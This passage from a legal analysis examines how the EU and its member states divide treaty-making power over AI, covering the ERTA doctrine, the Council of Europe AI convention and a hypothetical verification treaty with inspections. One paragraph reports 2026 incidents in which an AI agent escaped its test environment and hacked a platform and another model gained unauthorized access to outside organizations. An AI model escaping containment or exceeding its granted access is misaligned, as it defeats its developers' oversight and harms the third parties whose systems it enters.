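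The same thing could happen under an AI treaty. Suppose the treaty required companies to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and Denmark wanted to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ to cover smaller models. Suppose also that the minutes of a Council working party showed that the governments had agreed to improve incident reporting first and return to the threshold a year later. If Denmark sent its proposal to the treaty's secretariat anyway, the Commission could take Denmark to court and would probably win, even though Denmark only wanted stricter rules. Denmark would have a better case if there were no common strategy, because the Court relied on Sweden's departure from one. Denmark could also set the lower threshold at home if EU law allowed it.

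Critics think the Court has gone too far. Delgado Casteleiro and Larik argue in *The Duty to Remain Silent* that a duty to make best efforts has become a strict duty not to act, and that it falls mainly on the member states. This matters for AI because supporters of the third view promise governments a say, which is worth less if a government must stay quiet whenever the EU prefers to wait.

Germany faced the same limits over the rail convention. At the 2014 meeting, it voted against the EU position, which it then challenged in court without success. Its vote led to a second case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Germany* (2019), which Germany also lost. This discipline has some value for other countries, which can negotiate with the EU without worrying that a member state will reopen the deal soon afterward.

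### Declarations of competence

Other parties still need to know whether the EU or a national government is responsible for a given duty. Like the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the Stockholm Convention requires any organization that joins to submit a declaration of competence. The organization must also report any relevant change in its competence.

The Community's declaration under that convention is short and vague. In it, the Community claims a broad power over environmental policy, accepts responsibility for whatever obligations Community law covers at the time, and adds that "the exercise of Community competence is, by its nature, subject to continuous development." In the Swedish case, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that the declaration had no specific rules on how the Community and its members divided their powers. A Brazilian official trying to find out who was responsible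 for a particular pesticide would have to look it up in EU legislation.

A longer declaration goes out of date faster. The EU's declaration under the rail convention has an appendix listing the EU laws in force when it joined. Every law that the EU passes, amends or repeals afterwards can change how powers are divided between the EU and its members. The EU reserved the right to update the declaration but said it could use new powers before updating it, so other parties cannot assume that the list is complete. Even a complete declaration, such as the one the Court required of Euratom, is only sure to be accurate on the day the organization files it.

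AI law is likely to change faster than rail law. If the EU passed a law on access to data centres, responsibility for admitting inspectors could shift from the 27 national governments to the EU on the day the law took effect.

The rail convention offers a partial remedy. The EU tells the other parties, item by item, when it will vote in place of its members. When the EU and its members share power over an item, the EU's internal rules give the vote to whichever side holds most of that power. An AI treaty could similarly require the EU or the member state's government to confirm in advance which of them would arrange inspectors' access to each site. This would be more useful than a general declaration of how the EU and its members divide their powers, because inspectors need to know whom to contact about a particular site.

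### Istanbul, cybercrime and criminal assets

Recent treaties show how uneven joint membership can be. The Council of Europe's Istanbul Convention of 2011, on violence against women and domestic violence, falls partly within the EU's competence and partly within its member states'. The Commission first proposed that the EU sign it on a broader legal basis, but the proposal did not get enough support in the Council. In June 2017 the EU signed only for matters that the Council considered to be within the EU's exclusive competence, which were parts of asylum policy and of judicial cooperation in criminal cases.

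The Council then delayed the final decision to join, apparently waiting for all the member states to agree to be bound as well. As of November 2020, six had not ratified the convention, according to Agence Europe's *EU can conclude Istanbul Convention without common agreement of all Member States*. The European Parliament asked the Court whether the Council was allowed to wait for this "common accord".

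The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Opinion 1/19* (2021) that the Council may wait for all member states to agree to join a treaty, but may not make their unanimous agreement a condition of the EU joining. Otherwise, any one government could keep the EU out by refusing to join itself. A qualified majority in the Council can end the discussion and decide at any time. The Court also allowed the Council to split its decision in two where Ireland or Denmark, which have opt-outs from EU justice policy, was not taking part in some of the measures. The Council might need to do the same for an AI treaty that required criminal penalties.

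The EU ratified the Istanbul Convention in 2023. *Comment on the Opinion 1/19 of the Court of Justice* (Niedźwiedź, 2023) notes that all member states had signed it by then, but several, including Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Hungary, had not ratified it. The EU and its members can therefore join a treaty "together" even if some members join later or not at all.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is a closer parallel for AI because it is global and concerns digital technology. It requires countries to criminalise offences such as online fraud and to share electronic evidence. The Commission considers the subject a shared competence, except for parts such as data protection, where existing EU rules give the EU exclusive competence. It also wants member states to take a uniform approach to reservations, which let a party exclude or limit some of a treaty's obligations. Otherwise, they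 could be bound by different obligations under the same convention.

The United Nations records that 71 states and the EU signed the convention in Hanoi in October 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Joint declaration by the Union and its Member States* (2025), prepared for the ceremony, says that "several" member states were signing that day and others were working to sign later. Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a list kept by the Dutch government, shows that 13 member states signed in Hanoi. Germany and Estonia followed in June 2026. By mid-July, 15 of the 27 member states had signed, and Italy and the Netherlands were among those that had not.

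At that point only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam had ratified the UN cybercrime convention, which needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. The EU and each member state ratify it separately under their own procedures, according to the European Commission's *Commission signed UN Convention to step up the fight against cybercrime* (2025).

*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that talks in January 2026 failed to produce agreed rules for the conference of the convention's parties, mainly because of disputes over the role of outside groups. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) says that a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol. Once the convention is in force and the EU has joined, the EU will be able to vote on protocols, with one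 vote for each member state that is a party. If only 15 member states had joined by the time of a vote, the EU would have 15 votes instead of 27.

An even smaller group of member states joined the EU in signing a Council of Europe treaty on criminal assets in October 2026. The treaty, a protocol to an older convention on money laundering, strengthens governments' powers to confiscate the proceeds of crime, including crypto-assets. The first signatories were the EU, three of its members (Greece, Hungary and Luxembourg), Georgia, Monaco, Montenegro, San Marino and the United Kingdom (Council of Europe, 2026). More may sign later, and the first-day list partly reflects which governments had finished their paperwork. Still, a government's record on one treaty is a poor guide to what it will do about the next, since Hungary signed this one at once after years of refusing to ratify the Istanbul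 Convention.

### Who answers to other countries

The main criticism of joint membership is that other parties cannot tell whether the EU or a member state is responsible for a given obligation. If a company turned international inspectors away from a data centre near Frankfurt, the German government might say that access to commercial sites is a matter for the EU, while the Commission might say that it is a matter for Germany because the army rents part of the building. The country that asked for the inspection could not settle the argument, because the answer depends on EU law. Even Germany and the Council needed three years in court to settle who had power over a few amendments on rail transport. In the Swedish case, the Court of Justice of the European Union acknowledged that conflicting action by the EU and its members could create legal uncertainty for other parties.

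Supporters reply that the other country does not need to know which of them is responsible. It can complain to both Germany and the EU, and neither can answer that it never joined the treaty. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, an organization and its members are jointly liable if they fail to say within a reasonable time which of them is responsible for a matter, or if they contradict each other. A similar clause in an AI treaty would give Germany and the EU a strong reason to settle their disagreement quickly.

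The reply is weaker if the treaty limits each party to duties within its own powers, because a party can then answer a complaint by disputing whether the duty was within its powers. It fails altogether for a government that has not joined the treaty. Negotiators could reduce the first problem by assigning duties in the text, as the 1973 Euratom agreement does. Governments could be responsible for military sites, the EU for commercial ones, and both for sites that serve both purposes. Negotiators could address the second problem by letting the EU join only if every member state with large data centres ratifies the treaty, but any of those governments could then keep the EU out by refusing to ratify.

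## Fourth view: the EU should join alone

If the EU joined an AI verification treaty by itself, no member government could keep it out by refusing to ratify, and other countries would have a single party to hold responsible. But the main argument for this view is that separate promises by member states could undermine the AI Act, which sets the same conditions for selling an AI system in all 27 of them. If Ireland promised the United States that companies on its territory would hand over complete safety test results, while Spain promised Japan only summaries, developers could choose the country whose promises suited them. The EU would then no longer have a single set of rules on testing, even though nobody had amended the AI Act.

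Supporters think that even if all 27 governments made the same promise, the EU could not change its own law on testing without making its members break the treaty or persuading the other parties to amend it. A treaty that the EU had not joined would then limit what the European Parliament and the Council could do. They conclude that the EU should make the treaty commitments on testing because it makes the law.

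As with joint membership, EU law would bind the member states to the EU's promises, and the Commission could sue a government that turned inspectors away from a commercial data centre. If the government ignored the judgment, the Court could fine it. A foreign country relying on a promise from Spain alone would have no such court to turn to. Cases like this take years, though, so they would not get inspectors in quickly.

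The EU has already ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention alone. The legal argument for doing so originated in a dispute about lorry drivers.

### The ERTA test

In the 1960s, European governments were negotiating an agreement through a UN commission on how long lorry and bus crews could drive before resting. Five of the European Community's six members signed a first version in 1962, but too few countries ratified it. During talks on a second version, in March 1969, the Community adopted its own regulation on driving and rest times. A year later the Council agreed that the member states would finish the negotiations and join the agreement as individual countries. The Commission asked the European Court of Justice to annul that decision.

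Lawyers call the 1971 judgment ERTA, after the European Road Transport Agreement. The Community's founding treaty did not mention transport agreements with other countries. The Court nevertheless held that once the Community has adopted common rules, its members lose the right, "acting individually or even collectively", to make commitments to other countries that affect those rules. The Commission still lost the case. The talks were nearly over and changing negotiators could have endangered them, so the Court let the member states finish, provided they acted together in the Community's interest.

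In 2009 the Lisbon Treaty wrote the principle into Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article gives the EU exclusive competence over treaties that "may affect common rules or alter their scope" and over any treaty that an EU law provides for. The EU could therefore strengthen its claim to exclusive competence over a future AI treaty by passing a law that provides for one.

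### Broadcasters and blind readers

The Court has interpreted "may affect" broadly. Case C-114/12, decided in 2014, concerned another Council of Europe treaty, a planned convention to protect broadcasters against unauthorized copying and retransmission of their programmes. In 2011 the Council of the EU and the member governments had decided that the Commission would negotiate on matters within the EU's competence and the Council's presidency would negotiate for the member states on the rest. The Commission wanted to negotiate on everything. The Council replied that EU law covered only part of the subject. For instance, EU law protected broadcasters against wireless retransmission, but the convention might also deal with cable and the internet.

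The Court annulled the 2011 decision. It held that a treaty can affect common rules even if their scope is not exactly the same, as long as the treaty falls within an area that those rules already cover to a large extent. Member states must then leave the treaty to the EU, even if nothing in it contradicts EU law. But the Court also held that whoever claims exclusive competence must prove it by comparing the treaty with EU law in detail. The EU's lawyers therefore cannot claim every AI treaty for the EU just because the EU has passed a law on AI.

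In Opinion 3/15 (2017), the Court held that the EU could join the Marrakesh Treaty without its member states. The treaty requires countries to let people make accessible copies of books for blind readers without the copyright holder's permission. An EU directive already allowed member states to permit such copies but did not require them to, and several governments argued that they therefore kept their power over the subject. The Court rejected this argument because governments could use the option only within limits set by the directive, and the treaty would turn the option into a duty. The EU ratified the treaty alone in 2018. By the same reasoning, the fact that the AI Act leaves some decisions to member states would not necessarily preserve their treaty powers over AI.

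In its proposal on the AI convention, the European Commission cites both rulings and two more from 2014. One stopped governments from deciding separately whether to accept new countries into a convention on child abduction. The other concerned an Italian law under which some benefits for imported green electricity depended on an agreement between Italy and the exporting country.

The test has an exception that could matter for AI. In Opinion 2/91, the Court found that the Community had no exclusive competence over the parts of a labour convention on chemicals at work where both the convention and Community law set only minimum standards, because Community law already allowed governments to promise more than its minimum. If an AI treaty and EU law both set minimum standards for testing, member states could argue that they were still free to join.

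### What the AI convention requires

The AI convention protects people's rights and does not limit how powerful an AI system may be. It covers "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and duties directly or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch treaty database, the EU and Norway have chosen to apply the principles directly, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

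Most of the duties are broad. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures on matters such as transparency, equality, privacy and accountability, so a country with adequate laws may not have to pass any new ones. People whose rights an AI system could seriously affect must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest a decision. Parties must also try to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

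Article 16 comes closest to safety regulation. It requires parties to have measures for identifying, documenting and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including, where appropriate, tests before a system's first use. Parties must consider whether to ban or suspend some uses of AI, but they don't have to ban any.

Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety* lists the 11 non-member countries that helped draft the convention: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Any of them can sign it. China and India did not take part, so they could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if the parties unanimously agree to invite them.

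The EU did not need a regional organization clause because Article 30 names it. Other regional organizations cannot join, since the article on later invitations covers only states. A global treaty would probably need a more general clause, unless its negotiators were willing to make an exception for the EU alone.

### The overlap with the AI Act

The European Commission proposed on 3 June 2025 that the EU conclude the convention without its member states. Article 114, which the Commission chose as the legal basis, gave the EU the power to join but did not make that power exclusive. The Commission therefore also applied the ERTA test, comparing whom the convention and the AI Act cover, what they require and what they exclude.

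The two texts do resemble each other:

| Subject | AI convention | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | Article 2, following the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | Article 3, also following the OECD |
| Who has duties | Public authorities and, in a way each party chooses, companies | Public bodies and companies |
| Managing risks | Article 16, for systems that could affect rights | Article 9, for high-risk systems |
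| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Article 15 | Article 50 |
| Complaints to an authority | Article 14 | Article 85 |
| Supervised test environments | Article 13 | Article 57 |
| Bans | Article 16, a duty to consider them | Article 5, a list of banned practices |
| Exclusions | Article 3: defence, national security and most research | Article 2: systems used only for defence, the military or national security, and most research |

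The Commission concluded from this overlap that the convention might affect common rules or alter their scope. It therefore concluded that the EU had exclusive competence and that the agreement should be "EU only". The Council of the EU accepted this in April 2026, writing that the convention and the Act "coincide to a large extent" and that only the EU should become a party.

Besides the AI Act, the Council relied on other laws, including those on data protection, discrimination, online platforms, political advertising and defective products. These fill some of the gaps. For instance, the convention requires parties to protect people's access to public debate, and EU laws on platforms and political advertising address this more directly than the AI Act does.

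Some of these other laws support exclusive competence less strongly. The two discrimination directives let member states protect people more than the EU requires, and Article 22 of the convention lets parties go further than it requires. If a court looked at discrimination separately, it might apply the exception for minimum standards. It would be less likely to do so for the convention as a whole, because the AI Act mostly sets uniform rules that member states may not exceed.

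The exclusions also match less closely than the Commission suggests. The convention does not require parties to apply it to activities "related to" protecting national security. The AI Act excludes only systems used exclusively for military, defence or security purposes, so it can cover a system that both the police and an intelligence service use. This barely weakens the Commission's case, because EU law covers more than the treaty here.

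The timing of the AI Act also helped the EU's case. The EU adopted the Act on 13 June 2024, less than four weeks after the Council of Europe adopted the convention's text. The Act entered into force on 1 August, five weeks before the EU signed the convention. If it had taken another year, the Commission would have had to rely on a draft. The Court does consider how EU law is likely to develop, but a proposal that Parliament and the Council might still rewrite is weaker evidence than a law in force. The EU's claim to join an AI treaty alone can therefore depend on whether it passes its own legislation before the treaty is signed.

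### The Council's vote and Portugal's objection

Governments disagreed about competence before the EU signed. They voted by written procedure, and the vote closed on 28 August 2024, eight days before the signing ceremony in Vilnius. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024) records 24 member states in favour and three abstaining, without naming the three. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against when the Council decides by qualified majority, but three governments could not have blocked the decision because a blocking minority needs at least four.

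Portugal welcomed the convention but rejected the reasoning for the EU joining it alone. In a statement dated 27 August, it argued that the convention does not completely exclude national security. Article 3 of the convention exempts security activities "with the understanding" that parties conduct them in line with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for democratic institutions. The AI Act contains no such condition because it does not apply to those activities. Portugal therefore thought that Article 3(2) TFEU did not cover the subject and that competence was shared.

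Portugal's argument applies to only a few words of the convention, and the Court's test allows for some mismatch between a treaty and EU law. But the cases on broadcasters and blind readers concerned subjects that the EU could have regulated more fully, whereas it cannot regulate the work of national intelligence services. A broad reading of "may affect common rules" does not give the EU a power that its founding treaties leave to the member states.

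The statement is less clear about what should follow. It describes national security as the exclusive responsibility of each member state, then calls the competence shared. If the condition on security activities created a more than incidental duty that only member states could accept, the member states would have had to join too. If the competence was shared, the Council could still have chosen to let the EU join alone, as the Court explained in the case on rail transport.

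The Council of the EU dealt with the problem in its 2026 decision by telling the Commission not to discuss or take a position on national security uses of AI at the convention's Conference of the Parties. If Norway asked at the conference whether a European intelligence service was respecting the convention's condition, the EU's representative would have to decline to answer, and no member state would be present as a party to answer instead. This may be tolerable in a human rights convention, but the other parties to a verification treaty would want answers about such uses.

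The Commission and France also made statements, mostly about votes at that meeting. The Commission further objected that the Council had again included a provision on signing in its decision. The Court had ruled in April 2024 that arranging signatures is the Commission's task, except for agreements on foreign and security policy.

### From signature to ratification

Sources differ on whether Montenegro signed alongside the EU in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Commission's proposal lists it among ten states that did, but the Dutch treaty database dates its signature to 5 November. Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* also leaves it off the list of first signatories.

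The Commission took nine months to propose that the EU conclude the convention. The European Parliament gave its consent nine months later, on a joint recommendation from its committees on the internal market and on civil liberties. The Council of the EU adopted its decision six weeks after that, and the EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of the Council of Europe's ministers in Chișinău, Moldova.

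A large part of the fourth view's appeal is that no national parliament had to ratify the convention. The EU completed its procedures before any of the 20 states that have signed. It also had less legal work left than some of those states because the AI Act was already in place. Under Article 3 of the Council's decision, the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law.

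The member states keep a minor role in practice. The Commission will invite each of them to send one representative to meetings as part of the EU delegation. All 27 also sit on the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which must approve any amendment under Article 28 of the convention before the parties can accept it. The EU has no vote on that committee because it is not a member of the Council of Europe.

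An EU-only agreement does not always keep national governments out of decisions about a treaty. If an AI verification treaty gave a body like the UN General Assembly a say over amendments, the EU's 27 member states would vote there whether or not they were parties to the treaty.

### Defence, research and the lack of inspectors

Supporters of the fourth view can fairly say that other countries agreed to admit the EU to a binding AI treaty and that the EU completed the procedure without a national ratification. But that treaty is much weaker evidence about one with inspections, mainly because of what it leaves out.

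Article 3 excludes national defence entirely because the Council of Europe's statute keeps defence out of the Council's work. National security activities are also exempt, subject to the condition Portugal was concerned about. The convention gives other parties no right to ask how many chips a European army owns or what it trains on them.

The exemption for research may matter even more. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore normally not cover the months a company spends training a model, even the most powerful model in the world. A verification treaty would probably have to cover those months, since a limit on training is of little use if nobody can check compliance until the training is over. Parties to the convention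 must share useful information, as appropriate, about serious risks that arise in research, but no party can demand access to the research.

The parties check compliance through reports. Each party must report within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and companies. The Conference of the Parties will decide the format of the reports. It can also recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, but it has no inspectors and no right under the convention to enter buildings or test models.

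Each party must also designate an independent domestic body with the powers and staff to oversee compliance. This leaves Europe supervising itself, without the outside check that the IAEA provides on Euratom's inspections. Parties must settle disputes about whether one of them has broken the convention through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A party unhappy with the result can withdraw on little more than three months' notice.

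Suppose another country suspected that a company near Rotterdam was training a model in secret. Under the AI convention, that country could raise the matter at a meeting and wait for the EU's next report. Under a verification treaty, it might expect inspectors to enter the data centre within days, check the chips against a declared inventory and examine the records of training runs. The EU could meet its duties under the convention with laws it already had, but under the verification treaty it would need a law requiring the company to let inspectors in.

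The exclusions also helped the EU pass the ERTA test. The convention and the AI Act both leave out most security, military and research work, so the Commission could show that the two overlap closely. A verification treaty that covered those areas would be more useful, but it would overlap less with EU law, which would weaken the argument for the EU to join alone. The Council has said that it will assess competence separately for each future AI treaty.

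Supporters could respond by proposing to split the treaty, as the EU did with the Singapore agreement, and leave military data centres to a separate text for the member states. But a government that stayed out of that text could move a banned project to a military site, so other countries would have good reason to insist that the two texts enter into force together. That would require the national ratifications that the fourth view was supposed to avoid.

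### EU rules between EU members

Article 27(2) of the convention also protects EU law. Parties that are EU members must apply EU rules instead of the convention when they deal with one another on matters it covers. They must still respect the convention's object and purpose and apply it in full to other parties. Lawyers call this a disconnection clause, and Council of Europe treaties have included similar ones since the late 1980s.

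Suppose Germany, Austria and Japan were all parties to the convention. If Germany and Austria disagreed about how to supervise a hiring program that a company used in both countries, they would apply the AI Act, whereas Germany and Japan would apply the convention to a disagreement about the same program. EU countries could keep their common rules without checking whether each one matched the treaty's wording.

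The clause currently applies to no EU members, because none are joining. It would apply if they joined later, an option the Council has kept as a fallback in case the EU does not get 27 votes at the Conference of the Parties. The clause also covers other parties "to the extent that they are bound by" EU rules. These could include Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which adopt much of the EU's single market law through the European Economic Area agreement.

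Enlargement could also bring the clause into use. Seven signatories of the convention are candidates for EU membership: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. If Montenegro ratified the convention and then joined the EU, it would be a party to a treaty that the Council has reserved for the EU. It would then need either the EU's permission to remain a party or a plan for leaving.

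The same clause could cause trouble in an AI verification treaty, because it works for relations between two governments and international inspectors would not be working for either of them. The operator of a Dutch data centre might argue that only EU inspectors could check its dealings with a German customer, while the treaty's inspectors would want to see all of the site's records. Negotiators could prevent this by adding that EU rules between members do not limit international inspectors' access. Europe already has a similar arrangement for nuclear material, under which the IAEA can make its own checks at plants that Euratom has inspected.

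### Three ratifications from 19 countries

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU the convention's "first Party", but the convention is not yet in force, so the EU cannot enforce any rights under it.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five that Article 30 requires, but not towards the three that must come from member states of the Council of Europe. Four more are therefore needed, one of which could come from a country outside the Council of Europe, such as Canada or Japan.

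Of the Council of Europe's 46 members, the 27 that belong to the EU are not joining, so the three ratifications have to come from the other 19. According to the Dutch treaty database, 15 of those had signed by 23 October 2026: seven candidates for EU membership, along with Andorra, Armenia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey had not. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and the EU had also signed. Of the 21 signatories, only the EU had ratified.

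The database's change log shows that the EU's ratification was added 19 days after it took place, so a very recent ratification could be missing from the October list. Even so, two years after the signing ceremony, the convention had at most a small part of the support it needed.

Switzerland shows why some countries are slow to ratify. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify and signed the following month. But it has no general law on AI and wants to change its legislation first, adding rules on transparency, data protection, discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Swiss communications office (OFCOM) on 28 October 2026, the public consultation on a draft is due only in spring 2027. In June 2026, nearly two years after the United Kingdom signed, Lord Clement-Jones asked ministers in the House of Lords when it would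 ratify, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

If four suitable countries ratified on 10 December 2026, the three-month waiting period would end on 10 March 2027 and the convention would enter into force on 1 April, the first day of the next month. The EU's first report would then be due by April 2029. Switzerland is unlikely to be one of the four because of its timetable, and the other signatories would have to move much faster than they have so far.

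The EU has made it harder for the convention to enter into force by joining alone. If its member states had joined as well, any three of them could have supplied the necessary ratifications from the Council of Europe. A global treaty that needed 60 ratifications would face a larger version of this problem, because the EU and its member states would contribute one ratification instead of 28. Negotiators could count the EU's ratification as 27, or set a threshold based on something other than the number of parties. The Paris climate agreement, for example, needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. An AI treaty could use a share of the world's AI computing power instead, but if the threshold were high enough, the treaty could not enter into force without the United States.

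## How far EU law on AI gives the EU power to accept inspections

The four views differ first on how much power the EU already has over AI. If EU laws cover most of what a treaty requires, the EU can join alone, and its member states may need its permission to join. If those laws cover little, national governments have to make most of the commitments. The extent of coverage depends on what the treaty requires, so lawyers would have to check each obligation separately.

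### An illustrative treaty

The treaty below is only an illustration, and no government has proposed it. Its six duties are adapted from published research on verification.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) compares ten ways of detecting unauthorized data centres and training. The illustrative treaty therefore requires parties to register large data centres, report training runs above a compute threshold, admit foreign inspectors and track exported AI chips. Shavit (2023) suggested the last two measures in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* In that scheme, inspectors check a developer's training records against snapshots saved by the chips, and governments monitor the chip supply so that nobody can build a hidden stock.

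The duty to halt a training run on order is adapted from the limits on training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). The duty to declare military computing clusters draws on nuclear arms control, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines.

The table considers a hypothetical treaty with a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The treaty covers everyone who trains a model on a party's territory, including armies and companies that never release their models. The table applies the ERTA test, which is whether a treaty may affect EU rules or alter their scope.

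| Duty | Closest EU rule in force | Is EU competence exclusive? | Who could accept the duty today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register large data centres | Energy Efficiency Directive: yearly reports on energy use | Unlikely, because the directive sets minimum standards | The EU and its member states together |
| Report large training runs | AI Act, Articles 51 and 52: notice of models above 10²⁵ operations | Probably for models meant for the EU market, doubtful for others | The EU for models it regulates, member states for the rest |
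| Admit foreign inspectors | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92: information and access to models | Probably for tests of models on the market, but not for entry to data centres | The EU for some model tests, member states for buildings |
| Halt a run on order | AI Act, Article 93: restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Unlikely for training | Member states, if they pass laws for it |
| Declare military clusters | None, because Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes military uses | No | Member states |
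| Track exported AI chips | Dual-Use Regulation: export licences | Yes, as trade policy, without the ERTA test | The EU, or member states with its permission |

### Registering data centres

The EU already collects data on data centres to save energy. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires operators whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts to report each year on figures such as floor area, electricity use, water use and waste heat, which go into a European database. A few hundred modern AI chips draw that much power, so the threshold is low enough to cover any site that could train an advanced model. But operators do not have to report how many AI chips they have or who rents them, and sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

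The directive lets member states set stricter rules than its own, and a treaty register could too, so the ERTA test's exception for minimum standards would probably apply. The register would also serve a different purpose from the directive, which makes it harder to argue that EU law already covers the area to a large extent. The EU and its member states would therefore share the power to accept this duty.

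In practice, a treaty register would need little more than an extra line for AI chips on a form that operators already fill in. But the EU would need a law with a different legal basis, because the directive rests on the EU's energy powers, which could hardly support a rule whose main purpose is to check compliance with a security treaty.

### Reporting training runs

The AI Act comes closest to the illustrative treaty on training reports. It has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations). Under Article 52, the provider (the company that develops the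 model and puts it on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will.

The treaty's threshold is ten times the Act's, so every run the treaty covers would also be above the Act's threshold. If a company carries out a run of 10²⁶ operations at a constant rate over 100 days, it passes 10²⁵ on day 10 and must notify the Commission by day 24. The notice is probably due earlier, since companies plan runs of this size in advance. The Commission confirms in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that the duty begins when a provider knows it is developing such a model.

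If Ireland promised other countries reports in a different form and on different dates, the same company would face two reporting systems for one model. Under the ERTA test, the EU would therefore probably have exclusive competence over models on their way to the EU market.

The difficulty is with models that are not placed on the EU market. Article 2(1) applies the Act's rules on general-purpose models to providers that place them on that market, which means supplying them there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke,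 shows that the amendments of July 2026 left these exemptions unchanged.

The AI Act's duty to give notice during training is hard to reconcile with its exemption for development. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market.

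Incidents in 2026 made this a practical problem. Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* how an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The EU is investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), but it is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Constantin reports that lawyers argue the research exemption places testing outside the Act. The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission much, because it seems to apply only to tests that a company intends to run in the real world.

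### Models that stay inside the company

Some companies use their best models for months before releasing them, and could decide never to release them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers unreleased models, but describes one way it might.

The Act may reach unreleased models through AI systems, the products that companies build around models. It covers anyone who puts a system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An AI company whose staff in Paris use an unreleased model through an internal coding tool could therefore have placed that model on the market without selling it to anyone.

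The company could answer that it uses the model only for research. Pistillo reads the Act's research exemption narrowly, because it covers only scientific research, and only where research is the sole purpose. The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which defines it as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Work in a pilot plant or on full-scale production counts as product development under that law. By analogy, training a small model to study how dangerous behaviour arises would be scientific research. Using a powerful model to build the company's next commercial model would be product development, which the Act covers once the powerful model is in use.

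A fair objection to this reading is that Article 2(1) mentions putting systems into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. A recital can help interpret an article, but it cannot extend the law. Pistillo replies that the narrow reading would oddly apply the Act to weaker specialized AI that a company uses internally, but not to more powerful general-purpose models used the same way.

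Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act would not apply to every model that the treaty covers. Training before a model's first internal use would still be exempt, except from any duties that come with a planned release. A model that a company trains near Amsterdam and uses only in California might also be exempt, unless people in the EU use its output.

The more unreleased models the Act covers, the stronger the EU's claim to negotiate treaties about them without its member states. If the EU's Court of Justice adopted the narrow reading of the Act's scope in a dispute over a fine, it would weaken that claim, even though the case did not concern a treaty.

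### Admitting foreign inspectors

The European Commission's main powers to check a general-purpose model are in the AI Act's Articles 91 and 92, which the 2026 amendments did not change. Article 91 lets it ask a provider for the documents the Act requires and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. It may request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code.

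The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out these powers in more detail. Access may extend to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off its logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators are testing. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion.

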